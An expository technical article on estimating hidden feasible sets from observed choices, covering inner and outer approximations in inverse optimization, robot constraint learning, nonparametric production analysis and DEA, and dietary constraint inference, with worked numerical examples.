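# Inner and Outer Estimates of Feasible Sets Inferred from Observed Decisions

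## What observed choices reveal about hidden limits

Constraint inference tries to work out which options were available to a person or machine from their past decisions. Firms choose production plans, people choose meals and robots choose paths, all within limits that are often unwritten. Sometimes the written limits differ from the ones people follow. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, describe such a case in cancer radiotherapy, where clinical guidelines set upper and lower limits on dose measures, but oncologists may approve plans that break the guidelines and reject others that meet them. Proposing a new plan requires knowing the limits that oncologists actually apply, and past decisions are the main evidence of those limits.

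Several fields study how to infer the feasible set, meaning all options that satisfy a decision-maker's constraints, from observed decisions. Operations researchers treat this as part of inverse optimization. Roboticists call it learning constraints from demonstrations, where a demonstration is an observed sequence of states and actions. Machine learning researchers call it inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tabulates eighteen approaches to it. Observed decisions seldom determine the feasible set completely, but they support two estimates of it. The inner estimate contains only options certain to be allowed, and the outer estimate contains every option not yet ruled out.

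### The forward problem and its inverse

The decision-maker solves the forward problem, which Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) write in *Inverse Optimization* as minimising f(x, θ) over all x in X(θ). Here x is the decision, f is the objective, X is the feasible set, and θ is the parameters that determine f, X or both. The inverse problem is to find a θ that makes observed values of x optimal or nearly optimal.

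Most of this literature recovers the objective and takes the constraints as given. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh turn that round. Their forward problem is linear:

minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and Gx ≥ h

The researcher knows the vector c, which gives the weight of each quantity in the objective, and also G and h, which might encode a published minimum or a physical law. A and b are the hidden limits. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, divide the known from the unknown in the same way for robots, where one "decision" is a whole path. They assume that the researcher knows how the controls move the robot, how hard the motors can push, and where the path starts and ends. The unknown is a safe set that all the robot's tasks share.

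The most important assumption in inferring constraints from observed choices is that the objective is known. Suppose a driver always goes the long way round a park. The park may be closed to cars, or the driver may like the longer road. Liu and colleagues note that various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why the field usually takes the reward as given. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh add that if both the objective and the constraints are unknown, a researcher can always find some objective under which a given point is optimal, and the exercise loses its practical use. But people rarely state their objective. If the researcher wrongly assumes that the driver wants the shortest route, they will mistake the driver's preference for a constraint.

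### Three kinds of evidence

The least demanding evidence about hidden limits is an observed choice. If the decision-maker obeys the constraints, the choice was feasible. This inference does not require specifying an objective or assuming that the decision-maker chooses well.

An observed choice reveals much more if it was the best one available, because every better option must then have been infeasible. In the linear problem, if x⁰ is the observed decision with the lowest value of c·x, and it is truly optimal, then no feasible point has a value below c·x⁰. The whole feasible set therefore lies on one side of a flat boundary through x⁰. Chou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to paths. Any path that has a lower objective value than the demonstrated one and obeys the known constraints must violate the unknown one. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), on controlling robots from instructions in ordinary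 language, simulates random inputs and keeps those with a lower objective value than the demonstration, on the ground that they must break a constraint.

Real decision-makers are only roughly optimal, so their choices support weaker inferences about hidden limits. Chou and colleagues allow a demonstration's cost to be up to 1 + δ times that of the best safe path. If δ is 0.1 and the demonstrated path has a cost of 110, the best safe path could have a cost as low as 100. Only paths with a cost below 100 are then certainly unsafe, and those between 100 and 110 could be safe.

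The third sort of evidence is an explicit refusal, which yields a known-infeasible example, as when an oncologist rejects a treatment plan or a driving instructor grabs the wheel. Refusals can mislead, even though they seem the most direct evidence of the three. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh note that an oncologist may reject a plan that meets every guideline because they believe a better one is achievable. That refusal is a judgement about what is best, so a researcher who records the plan as infeasible will put the boundary in the wrong place.

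### Every candidate that fits

Suppose a bridge has an unposted weight limit. An observer knows that the limit is between 0 and 10 tonnes and that any load up to the limit may cross. The observer has watched ten loads cross, and the heaviest weighed 7 tonnes.

Each possible limit gives a candidate feasible set. A limit of 5 tonnes conflicts with the data because a 7-tonne load crossed, but limits of 7, 8.2 and 10 tonnes agree with it. A candidate that agrees with all the data and the stated assumptions is a consistent set, and the collection of all consistent candidates is the version space. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) developed the idea for programs that learn rules from positive and negative examples, and applied it to chemical spectroscopy. The method keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and removes those that conflict with each new one. The inverse-optimization literature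 has a similar concept, the inverse-feasible set, which Chan and colleagues define as all the parameter values under which an observed decision is optimal.

The two estimates follow directly:

- The inner approximation is the intersection of all consistent sets. An option belongs to it only if every consistent candidate allows it.
- The outer approximation is their union. An option belongs to it if at least one consistent candidate allows it.

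For the bridge, the inner approximation runs from 0 to 7 tonnes and the outer one from 0 to 10. Loads above 7 and up to 10 tonnes are in the undetermined region because some limits consistent with the observations allow them and others forbid them. Once the 7-tonne load is known, the other nine loads add no information.

Listing every set in a version space is usually impractical, but checking a single option is easier. One can assume that the option is allowed and search for a consistent set that includes it. If no such set exists, the option is certainly forbidden. Chou and colleagues do this with a map divided into cells, marking one cell safe at a time and using a solver to check whether a consistent map still exists. Robotics papers tend to describe the forbidden region instead of the allowed one, which swaps union and intersection. The intersection of the candidate unsafe regions is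 everything outside the outer approximation. Their union, which *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) treats as the possibly unsafe states, is everything outside the inner approximation.

Suppose the observer now learns that a guard turned back a 9-tonne load for being too heavy. This rules out limits of 9 tonnes or more, so the undetermined region shrinks to the loads between 7 and 9 tonnes. The certain region doesn't change, because a refusal at 9 is no evidence that 7.5 is allowed.

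Suppose instead that the haulier wants to carry as much as possible. If the limit had been above 7, the haulier would have loaded more, so the limit is exactly 7 and the undetermined region disappears. This conclusion depends on the haulier having been free to load more that day. If the yard held only 7 tonnes of gravel, the crossing shows only that the limit is at least 7. The nine lighter loads also cast doubt on the assumption, since a haulier who always filled up to the limit would have carried 7 tonnes every time. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh avoid this contradiction by requiring only the best observation to be optimal and the rest to be feasible. Under the looser assumption that the haulier leaves up to a tenth of the permitted weight unused, the limit could be as high as 7 ÷ 0.9, or about 7.8 tonnes.

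Chou and colleagues tested how much can be learned by assuming that a demonstrator takes the shortest safe path. They used a five-by-five grid in which any cell could be safe or unsafe, giving 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible sets of safe cells. Four demonstrated paths showed that the cells they crossed were safe, which left 256 possibilities. Inferring that all shorter paths were unsafe left 3. These could not be distinguished because two cells remained in doubt and no task offered a shorter path through just one of them. Further demonstrations cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity, however many there are.

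Version spaces are known to be vulnerable to errors in the observations. If the guard lets a 7-tonne load cross and then turns back a 6-tonne load by mistake, no limit fits both decisions, so the version space and both estimates are empty. ArtInt, an online textbook of artificial intelligence, warns that a single misclassified example can throw off the whole system. One remedy, which Chan and colleagues call data-driven inverse optimization, is to penalise each departure from a perfect fit instead of requiring one.

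### What the assumed shape contributes

The bridge example assumed that any load up to the limit may cross. Without this assumption, the feasible set could be just the ten observed weights, or those weights plus 3.14 tonnes. The intersection of all sets consistent with the record is the ten weights themselves, so the observer could not even be sure that a load of 6.99 tonnes was safe. In general, with no assumption about shape, the inner approximation is the set of observed points, however many there are.

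In machine learning, "bias" means the assumptions that let a learner go beyond its examples. Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) argues that learners need them. Even the version-space method, which keeps every candidate that fits the examples, is biased because somebody chose which candidates to consider.

The most common assumption in this literature is that the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them, and it consists of all their weighted averages. A convex feasible set that contains the observed decisions must also contain their weighted averages, so their convex hull lies inside every convex set consistent with the observations.

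A lorry carries sand and gravel under unknown rules about how much of each it may carry. An observer has seen three loads, in tonnes of sand and gravel: (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5). If the feasible set is convex, (2, 2) must also be allowed, because it is half of the first load plus a quarter of each of the others. The convex hull of the observations is the triangle with the three loads at its corners. For linear constraints, Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh prove that every feasible set that contains the observations and makes the best one optimal must contain this hull and lie inside the half-space of points that are no better than the best observation. If the haulier wants to maximise total weight, the best observed total is 6 tonnes, so the half-space contains all loads totalling 6 tonnes or less.

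With two quantities, knowing the objective no longer makes the inner and outer estimates match. A load of 6 tonnes of sand and no gravel totals 6 tonnes, so it is inside the half-space that forms the outer estimate. But it is outside the triangle that forms the inner estimate, so we can't tell whether it is feasible.

When the feasible set is convex, one refusal can also rule out other points. Suppose (1, 1) is feasible and a guard turns back (4, 4). Then (7, 7) is infeasible too, because (4, 4) lies halfway between (1, 1) and (7, 7) and would be feasible if both of them were.

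A narrower assumption lets the observer infer more from the same data. If the observer assumes that only the total weight matters, the load of (5, 1) proves that every mixture up to 6 tonnes is allowed. The inner approximation then grows from the triangle to all such mixtures, including 6 tonnes of pure gravel. If the haulier maximises the total, the inner and outer estimates coincide, although the same data left a gap before. But if a separate rule caps gravel at 5.5 tonnes, the supposedly certain region now contains a forbidden load. The region is certain only if the true set belongs to the assumed family, and the data may give no sign that it doesn't.

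Even in ordinary cases, a feasible set may not be convex. For example, a robot can stand safely on either side of a pillar, but the midpoint between those positions is inside the pillar. Work on robot paths therefore relies on other assumptions, such as that the space is divided into a grid of cells or that obstacles have a given form.

A method that returns one fitted set instead of the two estimates must also choose among the candidate sets, and Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh show how arbitrary that choice can be. Given a single observation and at least as many unknown constraints as quantities, their basic model may return a set that fits the data perfectly but is nearly useless, because every constraint passes through the observed point and no other point is feasible.

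### Two ways to be wrong

An estimate of a feasible set can include an infeasible option or exclude a feasible one. If the assumptions hold, the inner approximation never makes the first error and the outer approximation never makes the second. A boundary drawn between the two could make either error. For example, if the observer posts a limit of 8 tonnes on the bridge, the sign allows unsafe loads if the true limit is 7.5 tonnes and turns away safe ones if it is 9.

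The errors from inner and outer approximations rarely do equal harm. Suppose the observed loads imply that a bridge's limit is between 7 and 10 tonnes, and the true limit is 7.5. A haulier who keeps to the inner approximation gives up half a tonne on each trip, while one who trusts the outer approximation may overload the bridge by 2.5 tonnes. The first kind of loss is called conservatism, which means excluding possibly feasible points in order to keep infeasible ones out. A lot of conservatism is justified to keep a robot away from a person, but much less to spare a dieter one unappetising suggestion. Weighing the two errors exactly would require a probability for each limit between 7 and 10, and therefore a model of how the loads came about.

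In tasks that unfold over time, some of the apparent conservatism is justified. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that learning from safe demonstrations recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failures. A car heading for a tree two metres away at motorway speed hasn't hit anything yet, but no safe driver is ever in that position, so the inferred constraint excludes it. A planner steering the same car needs this constraint, but for a car with better brakes it would forbid positions from which that car could still stop.

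Which estimate is more cautious depends on how it is used. A dispatcher deciding whether to send an 8-tonne lorry over the bridge should use the inner estimate, which excludes that load, and find another route. An inspector deciding whether to fine a driver who has already crossed with 8 tonnes needs the outer estimate, which includes that load, so the ten observed loads do not justify a fine.

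## Production possibilities inferred from firms' choices

Economists were bounding unknown feasible sets from both sides by the early 1970s. A firm's feasible set is its production possibility set, every combination of inputs and outputs that its technology can achieve. Accounts show what the firm bought and made and the prices it paid, but not the whole set. Economists usually assumed a formula and fitted it to the accounts. The best known, which Cobb and Douglas published in 1928, assumes among other things that doubling every input doubles output.

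Hanoch and Rothschild (1972), in *Testing the assumptions of production theory*, proposed examining the data before fitting a model. Allon, Beenstock and colleagues (2005), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Concave Production Technologies by Entropic Methods*, describe this as a litmus test on isoquants, the curves that join input combinations with the same output. Isoquants that cross or bend the wrong way contradict the theory. Hanoch and Rothschild saw that they could turn the test into an estimate of the technology, but they did not because the computation was heavy and they would have had to make "blithe parametric assumptions" about the errors.

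Afriat derived two frontiers for a single product in the same year, one from quantities alone and the other from both quantities and prices, according to Chavas and Cox (1994) in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Nonparametric Productivity Analysis*. Suppose one farm employs 4 workers, harvests 10 tonnes of wheat and pays each worker the value of 2 tonnes. Another employs 9 workers, harvests 16 tonnes and pays each the value of 1 tonne. How much could 6 workers harvest?

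Two farms use the same technology. The first employs 4 workers at a wage of 2 tonnes of the crop each and harvests 10 tonnes, and the second employs 9 workers at 1 tonne each and harvests 16 tonnes. If the production possibility set is convex, 6 workers could harvest at least 12.4 tonnes, which is three-fifths of the first farm's harvest plus two-fifths of the second's. The upper limit requires prices and the assumption that both farms maximise profit. The first farm's profit is 10 − 8 = 2 tonnes. If 6 workers could harvest more than 14 tonnes, that farm would have earned more by employing 6, so the upper limit is at most 14. The same argument applied to the second farm, whose profit is 7 tonnes, reduces it to 13. The most that 6 workers could harvest is therefore between 12.4 and 13 tonnes.

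### Bounds for firms that minimise cost

Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to test whether firms' data are consistent with profit maximisation or cost minimisation, estimate the technology and forecast what firms will do in new situations, without assuming a formula for the technology. Cost minimisation is the weaker theory because it takes the firm's output as given and assumes only that the firm buys the cheapest inputs that will produce it.

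Let firm i buy the bundle of inputs xᵢ at prices wᵢ and produce yᵢ. The weak axiom of cost minimisation, as Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, restates it, requires that

wᵢ·xᵢ ≤ wᵢ·xⱼ for every firm j with yⱼ ≥ yᵢ

In other words, no firm could have saved money by copying the inputs of another firm that made at least as much. Suppose three bakeries each make 100 loaves a day using labour and oven time. Bakery A uses 2 hours of labour and 8 hours of oven time, B uses 4 hours of each, and C uses 8 hours of labour and 2 of oven time. They face different input prices, so the table gives the cost of each combination at each bakery's prices.

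| Prices per hour (labour, oven) | A's bundle (2, 8) | B's bundle (4, 4) | C's bundle (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays (3, 1) | 14 | 16 | 26 |
| B pays (1, 1) | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| C pays (1, 3) | 26 | 16 | 14 |

Each bakery's own bundle is the cheapest in its row, so the data pass.

If the set of input bundles that can make 100 loaves is convex, its inner bound contains the convex hull of the three bundles that did. If a bakery can also leave spare inputs idle (free disposal), the bound adds every bundle with at least as much of each input as some bundle in the hull. The hull includes (3, 6), halfway between A's bundle and B's.

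The outer bound comes from the prices. B spent 8, so every workable bundle of L hours of labour and M hours of oven time satisfies L + M ≥ 8. Similarly, A's choice gives 3L + M ≥ 14, and C's gives L + 3M ≥ 14. The outer bound is the intersection of these three half-spaces. Where all decisions share one known objective, as in the studies of people's diets, the half-spaces are parallel and only one of them matters. Here the prices differ, so the half-spaces have boundaries with different slopes and bound the set from several sides.

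The data rule out the bundle (3, 4) because it would have cost B only 7. The bundle (3, 5.5) satisfies all three inequalities but lies outside the hull, so it is undetermined. The undetermined region contains two thin triangles, one with corners at (2, 8), (3, 5) and (4, 4), and its mirror image on the other side of B. It also contains two open strips at the edges. For instance, the data do not rule out making 100 loaves with 14 hours of oven time and no labour.

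These bounds can also be used to forecast a fourth bakery's choice. If it pays 2 for labour and 1 for oven time, it can certainly make its 100 loaves for 12, the cost of either A's or B's bundle at those prices. No bundle in the outer bound costs less than 11. A cost-minimising bakery will therefore spend between 11 and 12, and its bundle will lie in the first triangle.

When firms produce different quantities, each may contribute to only one of the bounds. Take the set of input bundles that can make 100 loaves. A bakery that makes 120 loaves shows that its bundle is enough for 100, so it extends the inner bound. It gives no half-space for the outer bound, because it may have passed over a cheaper bundle that could make 100 loaves but not 120. A bakery that makes 80 loaves gives a half-space but no inner point.

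Varian notes that the axiom is sufficient as well as necessary, so if the data satisfy it, some well-behaved production set explains every choice. The inner bound is such a set. At firm i's prices, every observed bundle in it costs at least what firm i paid, so every weighted average of those bundles does too, and larger bundles cost more. The choices of cost-minimising firms can therefore never show that a technology is not convex. If the boundary has a dent, no prices make a point inside the dent the cheapest choice, so no firm is ever seen there. The outer bound holds even if there are dents, because it depends only on firms minimising cost.

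### Efficiency scores between the two bounds

Real data often fail the test. Maindiratta and Banker (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Technical and Allocative Efficiencies in Production*, study data for which no production set containing all the observations can explain every firm's choice as profit-maximising. They find the largest group of firms whose choices some such set could explain. They then consider every closed, convex set with free disposal that contains all the observations and makes this group profit-maximising. Chavas and Cox set out the resulting bounds. The inner bound uses every firm's quantities, and the outer bound uses half-spaces only from firms in the consistent group.

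The gap between the bounds gives a range of efficiency scores for each inefficient firm. Technical efficiency, a measure Farrell introduced in 1957, is the smallest fraction of its inputs with which a firm could still make its output. Suppose bakery D makes 100 loaves from (6, 10). Shrinking both inputs in proportion reaches the inner bound at about (3.27, 5.45) and the outer bound at (3, 5), so D's technical efficiency is between 0.50 and 0.55. D could certainly make the 100 loaves with 55% of its inputs, and might be able to with as little as 50%.

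Firms can also waste money by buying the wrong mix of inputs for the prices they face, which is allocative inefficiency. If D pays 1 an hour for each input, it spends 16, while the cheapest possible bundle costs 8 under either bound. D's overall efficiency, the product of its technical and allocative scores, is therefore exactly 0.5. If its technical score is 0.55, its allocative score is 0.92. If its technical score is 0.50, its mix is the cheapest one for those prices, and all its losses come from using too much of every input. Maindiratta and Banker give methods for finding the tightest limits on all three scores.

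They also proved that the upper limit on technical efficiency equals the score from data envelopment analysis (DEA), a technique that management scientists had developed separately. Simar and Wilson (2026), in *Nonparametric Models of Production*, trace it to Farrell's proposal to use the convex hull of the observations and to the linear programs that Charnes and colleagues wrote for it in 1978. For a firm with inputs x and output y, the program is:

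minimise θ subject to Σλᵢxᵢ ≤ θx, Σλᵢyᵢ ≥ y, Σλᵢ = 1 and λᵢ ≥ 0

The weights λᵢ build a composite firm from the observed ones. For D, the composite is 4/11 of A and 7/11 of B. DEA uses only the inner bound, so it needs neither prices nor the assumption that firms optimise. It compares each firm only with what others have certainly achieved, and so scores it as favourably as the data allow. A manager can defend a DEA score of 0.55 as proof of waste, but a score of 1 may only mean that the data contain no comparable firm.

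Chavas and Cox's study of US agriculture from 1950 to 1982 shows how wide the gap between the inner and outer bounds can be. They treated each year as a separate farm that used nine inputs to make six outputs, and compared all the years with a single technology. They assumed that each year was efficient for its time, so any shortfall measured technical progress still to come. Under the inner bound, every year scored 1, showing no progress in 32 years, because no weighted average of the years matched any year's outputs with proportionally less of every input. Under the outer bound, productivity rose by 72% measured by inputs saved, or 86% measured by extra output. A conventional index that relies on an assumed formula gave 65%. On the input measure, any growth from zero to 72% is consistent with the data and the assumptions. Chavas and Cox conclude that many formulas might fit such data, with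 little basis for choosing among them.

The inner bound did so badly partly because there were 15 quantities and only 33 years of data. Simar and Wilson measure this problem by converting a sample size into the number of observations that would give the same order of error in a correctly specified parametric model. By this measure, 33 observations in DEA with 15 quantities are equivalent to between two and three. The measure assumes that observations are independent, but successive years are not, so the true equivalent is probably no higher.

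Assuming convexity, when it holds, greatly reduces the number of firms needed for a precise estimate. With 15 quantities, halving the typical error takes about 256 times as many firms under this assumption, and about 33,000 times as many for an estimator that assumes only free disposal. But Simar and Wilson cite six studies in which the data did not support convexity. Such evidence is possible because their statistical model assumes that firms appear all along the boundary, including in any dents, and doesn't assume that they minimise cost. Without convexity, (3, 6) drops out of the bakeries' inner bound, because no bakery has been observed making 100 loaves with that little of both inputs.

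### Bad records and extreme firms

A single wrong record can make both bounds wrong. If a clerk enters B's inputs as (2, 2) instead of (4, 4), the supposedly certain region expands to contain every bundle with at least 2 hours of each input, and D's DEA score falls from 0.55 to 0.33. At A's prices the false bundle costs 8, but A paid 14, so A seems to have wasted money, and so does C. Maindiratta and Banker's procedure treats every recorded bundle as feasible, so it would keep the false record in the consistent group and discard the half-spaces from A's and C's correct records. The only condition left on the outer bound would be L + M ≥ 4.

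The opposite error does much less harm. If the clerk enters (8, 8), B fails the test and its half-space disappears. Its bundle also falls inside the hull of the others, so both bounds get looser but remain valid.

Jones and Edgerton, in *Testing Utility Maximization with Measurement Errors in the Data*, criticise such tests for making no allowance for random error. Varian's 1990 article recommends measuring how much money a violation involves. Suppose bakery G also pays 1 for each input and makes 100 loaves from (5, 3.2). It spends 8.2 and could have saved 2.4% by copying B. Varian suggests 5% as a reasonable threshold in most cases, so by that standard G is close enough to minimising cost. He adds that the pattern of violations is informative. If a firm would usually have done better with a choice it made later, it may not yet have had the technology needed for it.

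His 1985 proposal, which the 1990 article summarises, is to find, among data that pass the test, those closest to the recorded data. If closeness is measured by squared distance, each of the four figures for B and G changes by 0.05 hours, giving (4.05, 4.05) for B and (4.95, 3.15) for G, so that each bundle costs 8.1. Few bakeries time their work to within three minutes, so G's failure is very weak evidence against cost minimisation. If the smallest sufficient change were an hour, it would be hard to attribute the failure to recording error. The method thus depends on knowing roughly how accurate the records are.

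Allon and colleagues adjust the data without using prices. They multiply each firm's output by a factor, kept as close to 1 as possible, so that all the firms fit a concave production function (one with diminishing returns). Their frontier has firms on both sides instead of enclosing them all, but they must assume that the inputs are measured exactly.

Another approach leaves the records unchanged and moves the frontier inwards until the most extreme firms are outside it. Simar and Wilson describe two such frontiers. The order-m frontier is the lowest input among m firms drawn at random from those that produce at least as much as the firm being assessed, averaged over all possible draws. The quantile frontier, also called order-α, is set so that only a share 1 − α of the firms that produce at least as much use less input.

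Suppose that 99 bakeries each use 10 hours of labour and one more appears to use 2. The ordinary frontier is at 2 hours. With m = 25, a random draw of 25 bakeries includes the odd one about 22% of the time, so the order-m frontier is at 8.2 hours. With m = 100 it is at 4.9, and as m grows it approaches 2. The odd bakery does not affect the quantile frontier with α = 0.95, which stays at 10 hours, but with α = 0.995 the frontier is at 2 hours.

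The parameters m and α set the degree of conservatism. Simar and Wilson suggest computing the frontier for several values of m, such as 25, 50 and 100, and recording the share of firms left outside. The analyst can fix that share in advance, at 5% for example, or look for the value of m after which it falls more slowly, because the firms still outside are then likely to be outliers. For a fixed m, precision improves with sample size as fast as it does in a correctly specified formula, however many inputs and outputs there are. But the benchmark is less demanding, and if the outlying bakery really does need only 2 hours, the frontier at 10 leaves out the most useful observation in the data.

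Even a correctly recorded extreme firm may be a poor guide to what other firms can do, because it works in better conditions. Simar and Wilson write the overall production set as the union of the sets available under each set of conditions, such as weather or type of ownership. A bundle that is feasible for a farm in a wet valley may be impossible for one on a dry plateau, although both farms are in the same data set. Comparing each firm only with others in similar conditions solves this problem but leaves fewer firms in each comparison.

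## Implicit dietary rules inferred from daily meals

A dieter follows some rules that a nutritionist could list, such as a minimum amount of fibre, and others that nobody has written down. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh describe a mostly vegetarian person who limits meat to a few servings a week and a person who eats less dairy when eating certain vegetables. A meal planner that uses only the written rules will suggest food that these people won't eat. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's method infers the unwritten rules from a record of daily meals and a known objective, such as eating as much protein as possible. Because the objective is the same every day, only the day with the best objective value gives an outer bound on the feasible set.

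### Bounds on every region that fits

In the linear problem, the dieter minimises c·x subject to hidden constraints Ax ≥ b and known constraints Gx ≥ h, where x lists the servings of each food eaten in a day. If the goal is to maximise protein, c lists the negative of each food's protein per serving. Let x⁰ be the observed day with the lowest c·x. A region defined by linear inequalities fits the record if it contains every observed day, all its points meet the known constraints, and none of its points has a lower c·x than x⁰.

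Every region that fits must contain H, the convex hull of the observed days. If every observed day meets a linear constraint, so does any weighted average of the days, because an average of numbers that are all at least 5 is also at least 5.

Every region that fits must also lie inside S, the set of points that meet the known constraints and are no better than x⁰. If a region contained a better point, x⁰ would not have been the best choice.

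Neither bound can be tighter without further assumptions. S itself fits the record, so the data cannot rule out any point in it. For any point outside H, a flat boundary can separate that point from all of H. Cutting S along that boundary leaves a region that still fits the record but excludes the point, so no point outside H is certain to be feasible. H is therefore the inner approximation and S the outer one.

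Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's first numerical example has two quantities, which could be servings of fish and beans. The observed days are (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), the objective is to maximise the total, and the only known constraint is a total of at least 1. The best day is (2, 2), with a total of 4. H is the square in which both quantities run from 1 to 2, and S is the strip of points with a total between 1 and 4. The example allows negative amounts, so S is unbounded and contains points such as (10, −6). Requiring nonnegative amounts would reduce the area of S to 7.5, compared with 1 for H.

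As long as the objective stays the same, the highest total is 4 in every region that fits the record, but the choice of region matters when circumstances change. If the shop has only 1.6 servings of fish left, the best day in H is (1.6, 2), with a total of 3.6. In S, the dieter can still reach 4 with (1.6, 2.4), but the record contains no day with more than 2 servings of beans, so the dieter may refuse that meal.

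H has its own drawback for planning meals. With a linear objective, a planner that keeps to H can do no better than repeat a past day, unless a new constraint is added, as with the shortage of fish. This is because a linear objective always has a best point at a corner of H, and every corner is an observed day. For example, if the dieter's aim changes to eating as little fish as possible, the best days in H include (1, 1) and (1, 2), both of which were observed.

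### Removing the products of unknowns

To get a single region with explicit rules, the researcher must search for A and b. The difficult condition is that x⁰ must be optimal. In linear programming, x⁰ is optimal exactly when there are non-negative weights, y for the hidden constraints and w for the known ones, such that

Aᵀy + Gᵀw = c and b·y + h·w = c·x⁰

These equations guarantee that no feasible point does better than x⁰, because any feasible x satisfies

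c·x = y·(Ax) + w·(Gx) ≥ y·b + w·h = c·x⁰

A, b and y are all unknown, so the equations contain products of unknowns. These products make the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall.

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's solution uses the outer bound. Every region that fits lies inside the half-space c·x ≥ c·x⁰, so adding this half-space to the known constraints rules out none of them. Setting its weight to 1 and all other weights, including all of y, to 0 reduces the two equations to c = c and c·x⁰ = c·x⁰, which are true for any A and b. The only remaining conditions are that each observed day xᵏ satisfies each hidden constraint, aᵢ·xᵏ ≥ bᵢ. These are linear in the unknowns aᵢ and bᵢ because the servings in xᵏ are known numbers.

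The search also needs to exclude empty constraints such as 0 ≥ 0. In their experiments, Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh require the coefficients of each constraint to add up to 1 or −1, which a solver can treat as a choice between two cases. This requirement slightly restricts what the method can learn. For example, "no more dessert than vegetables" has coefficients 1 and −1, which add up to 0, so the model can only approximate it.

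On the two-food example, the original and simplified models gave the same answers. On a second example, with 19 observations and six hidden constraints, the nonlinear solver failed to find the best solution to the original model in most cases, and only the simplified model was usable.

### Loss functions as settings of conservatism

Infinitely many regions fit the recorded meals, so the researcher picks one by minimising a loss function. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh propose five such functions, each of which selects a different region between H and S.

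| Loss function | What it minimises | Result with four hidden constraints in the two-food example |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Changes to constraints the researcher already believed in | The prior constraints, if every observed day meets them |
| Indifference | Nothing | S |
| Adjacency | Total distance from all days to all constraints | S cut by the line of 1 serving of beans |
| Fairness | Differences between the days in their total distance to the constraints | A confined region with four distinct constraints |
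| Compactness | Distance from each day to its nearest constraint | Three distinct constraints, each through two of the days |
| Fairness, then adjacency | Adjacency among the equally fair regions | H |

The adherence measure is the distance from a prior estimate, which Chan and colleagues describe as the most common objective in classical inverse optimization. With this measure, data can loosen a prior rule but never tighten it. If the researcher starts with a limit of 3 servings of fish and the dieter never eats more than 2, the limit stays at 3 no matter how many days are recorded. If the starting limit is 1.8, the method raises it to 2 to admit the days with 2 servings.

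The adjacency measure favors constraints close to the observations, but it doesn't favor spreading them around the observations. The five days have a total distance of 2.5 from the line of 1 serving of beans, because two lie on it, one is 0.5 away and two are 1 away. The other three sides of the square also score 2.5. Using one side four times therefore scores the same as using each side once, and the solver returned one side four times. The resulting region allows a day of 4 servings of beans and no fish.

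Fairness avoids this repetition. If the constraints are the four sides of H, each day's distances add up to 2, so the region is perfectly fair. If all four constraints are the same side, the totals range from 0 to 4. But the square from 0 to 3 in each coordinate is also perfectly fair, because each day's distances add up to 6. Fairness alone doesn't bring the constraints close to the data, so Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh use adjacency to choose among the equally fair regions.

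The compactness loss is low when each day is near at least one constraint. Two opposite sides of the square touch all four corners, so the other two constraints cannot reduce the loss further. In the example, two of the four constraints were the same, which left out one side of the square. If that side is the limit of 2 servings of beans, the region includes a day of 1 serving of fish and 3 of beans.

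None of these measures lets the researcher set the degree of caution directly. The number of hidden constraints, which the researcher also chooses, limits how cautious the region can be. Drawing the square takes four constraints, and with three the region must extend beyond H somewhere.

### A hundred days of meals

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh applied their method to 100 days of eating, recorded as servings of 26 foods. Eight known constraints set minimums for carbohydrates, fibre and calories, and maximums for fat, sugar, cholesterol, calories and the number of servings. Using fairness first and compactness second, they inferred 30 more constraints, once assuming the dieter maximised protein and once assuming the dieter minimised sodium.

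With only the eight known constraints, the best diet for protein included more than nine servings of juice and six of sausage a day. The best diet for sodium had only three foods, with a lot of fruit. Adding the inferred constraints gave diets with smaller amounts of more foods, and the low-sodium diet then had six. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh also added up the differences in servings between each recommended diet and each recorded day. The inferred constraints cut the average total difference from 30.5 to 15.2 servings for the protein diet and from 19.0 to 14.5 for the sodium diet.

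They interpret this closeness to past meals as evidence that the diets are more palatable. But nobody tasted the diets, and any method that draws constraints around past meals will recommend something similar to them. A stronger test would hold out some of the days and count how many fall outside the region inferred from the rest, the kind of error rate that sampling guarantees bound. The inferred region also excludes anything better than the best recorded day, so the recommended diet can't contain more protein than the dieter would get by repeating that day's meals.

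The 100 days also probably don't show one person's rules. They come from a data set based on NHANES, a US survey of health and nutrition. *An Open-Source Dataset on Dietary Behaviors and DASH Eating Plan Optimization Constraints* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2020) describes a version of these data that is meant for linear models and covers different groups of people. According to *Inverse Learning* (2020), the survey contains two self-reported days for each of 9,954 people. If each observation is one of these days, the 100 must come from at least 50 people. H then contains averages of different people's days, such as a vegetarian's and a meat eater's, which might suit neither person.

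Daily records also cannot reveal a weekly limit, such as the vegetarian's limit on meat. *Inverse Learning* reports a related problem with the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure. DASH sets weekly amounts for some foods, and converting them into daily amounts made some nutrient minimums too strict for one-day records.

### When the best day was not the best possible

Unlike H, S is valid only if the best observed day was the best possible one. In the two-food example, the dieter might be willing to eat up to 2.5 servings of each food but never have done so on a recorded day. The highest possible total is then 5, but S allows totals only up to 4 and wrongly excludes (2.2, 2.2), while H is still correct.

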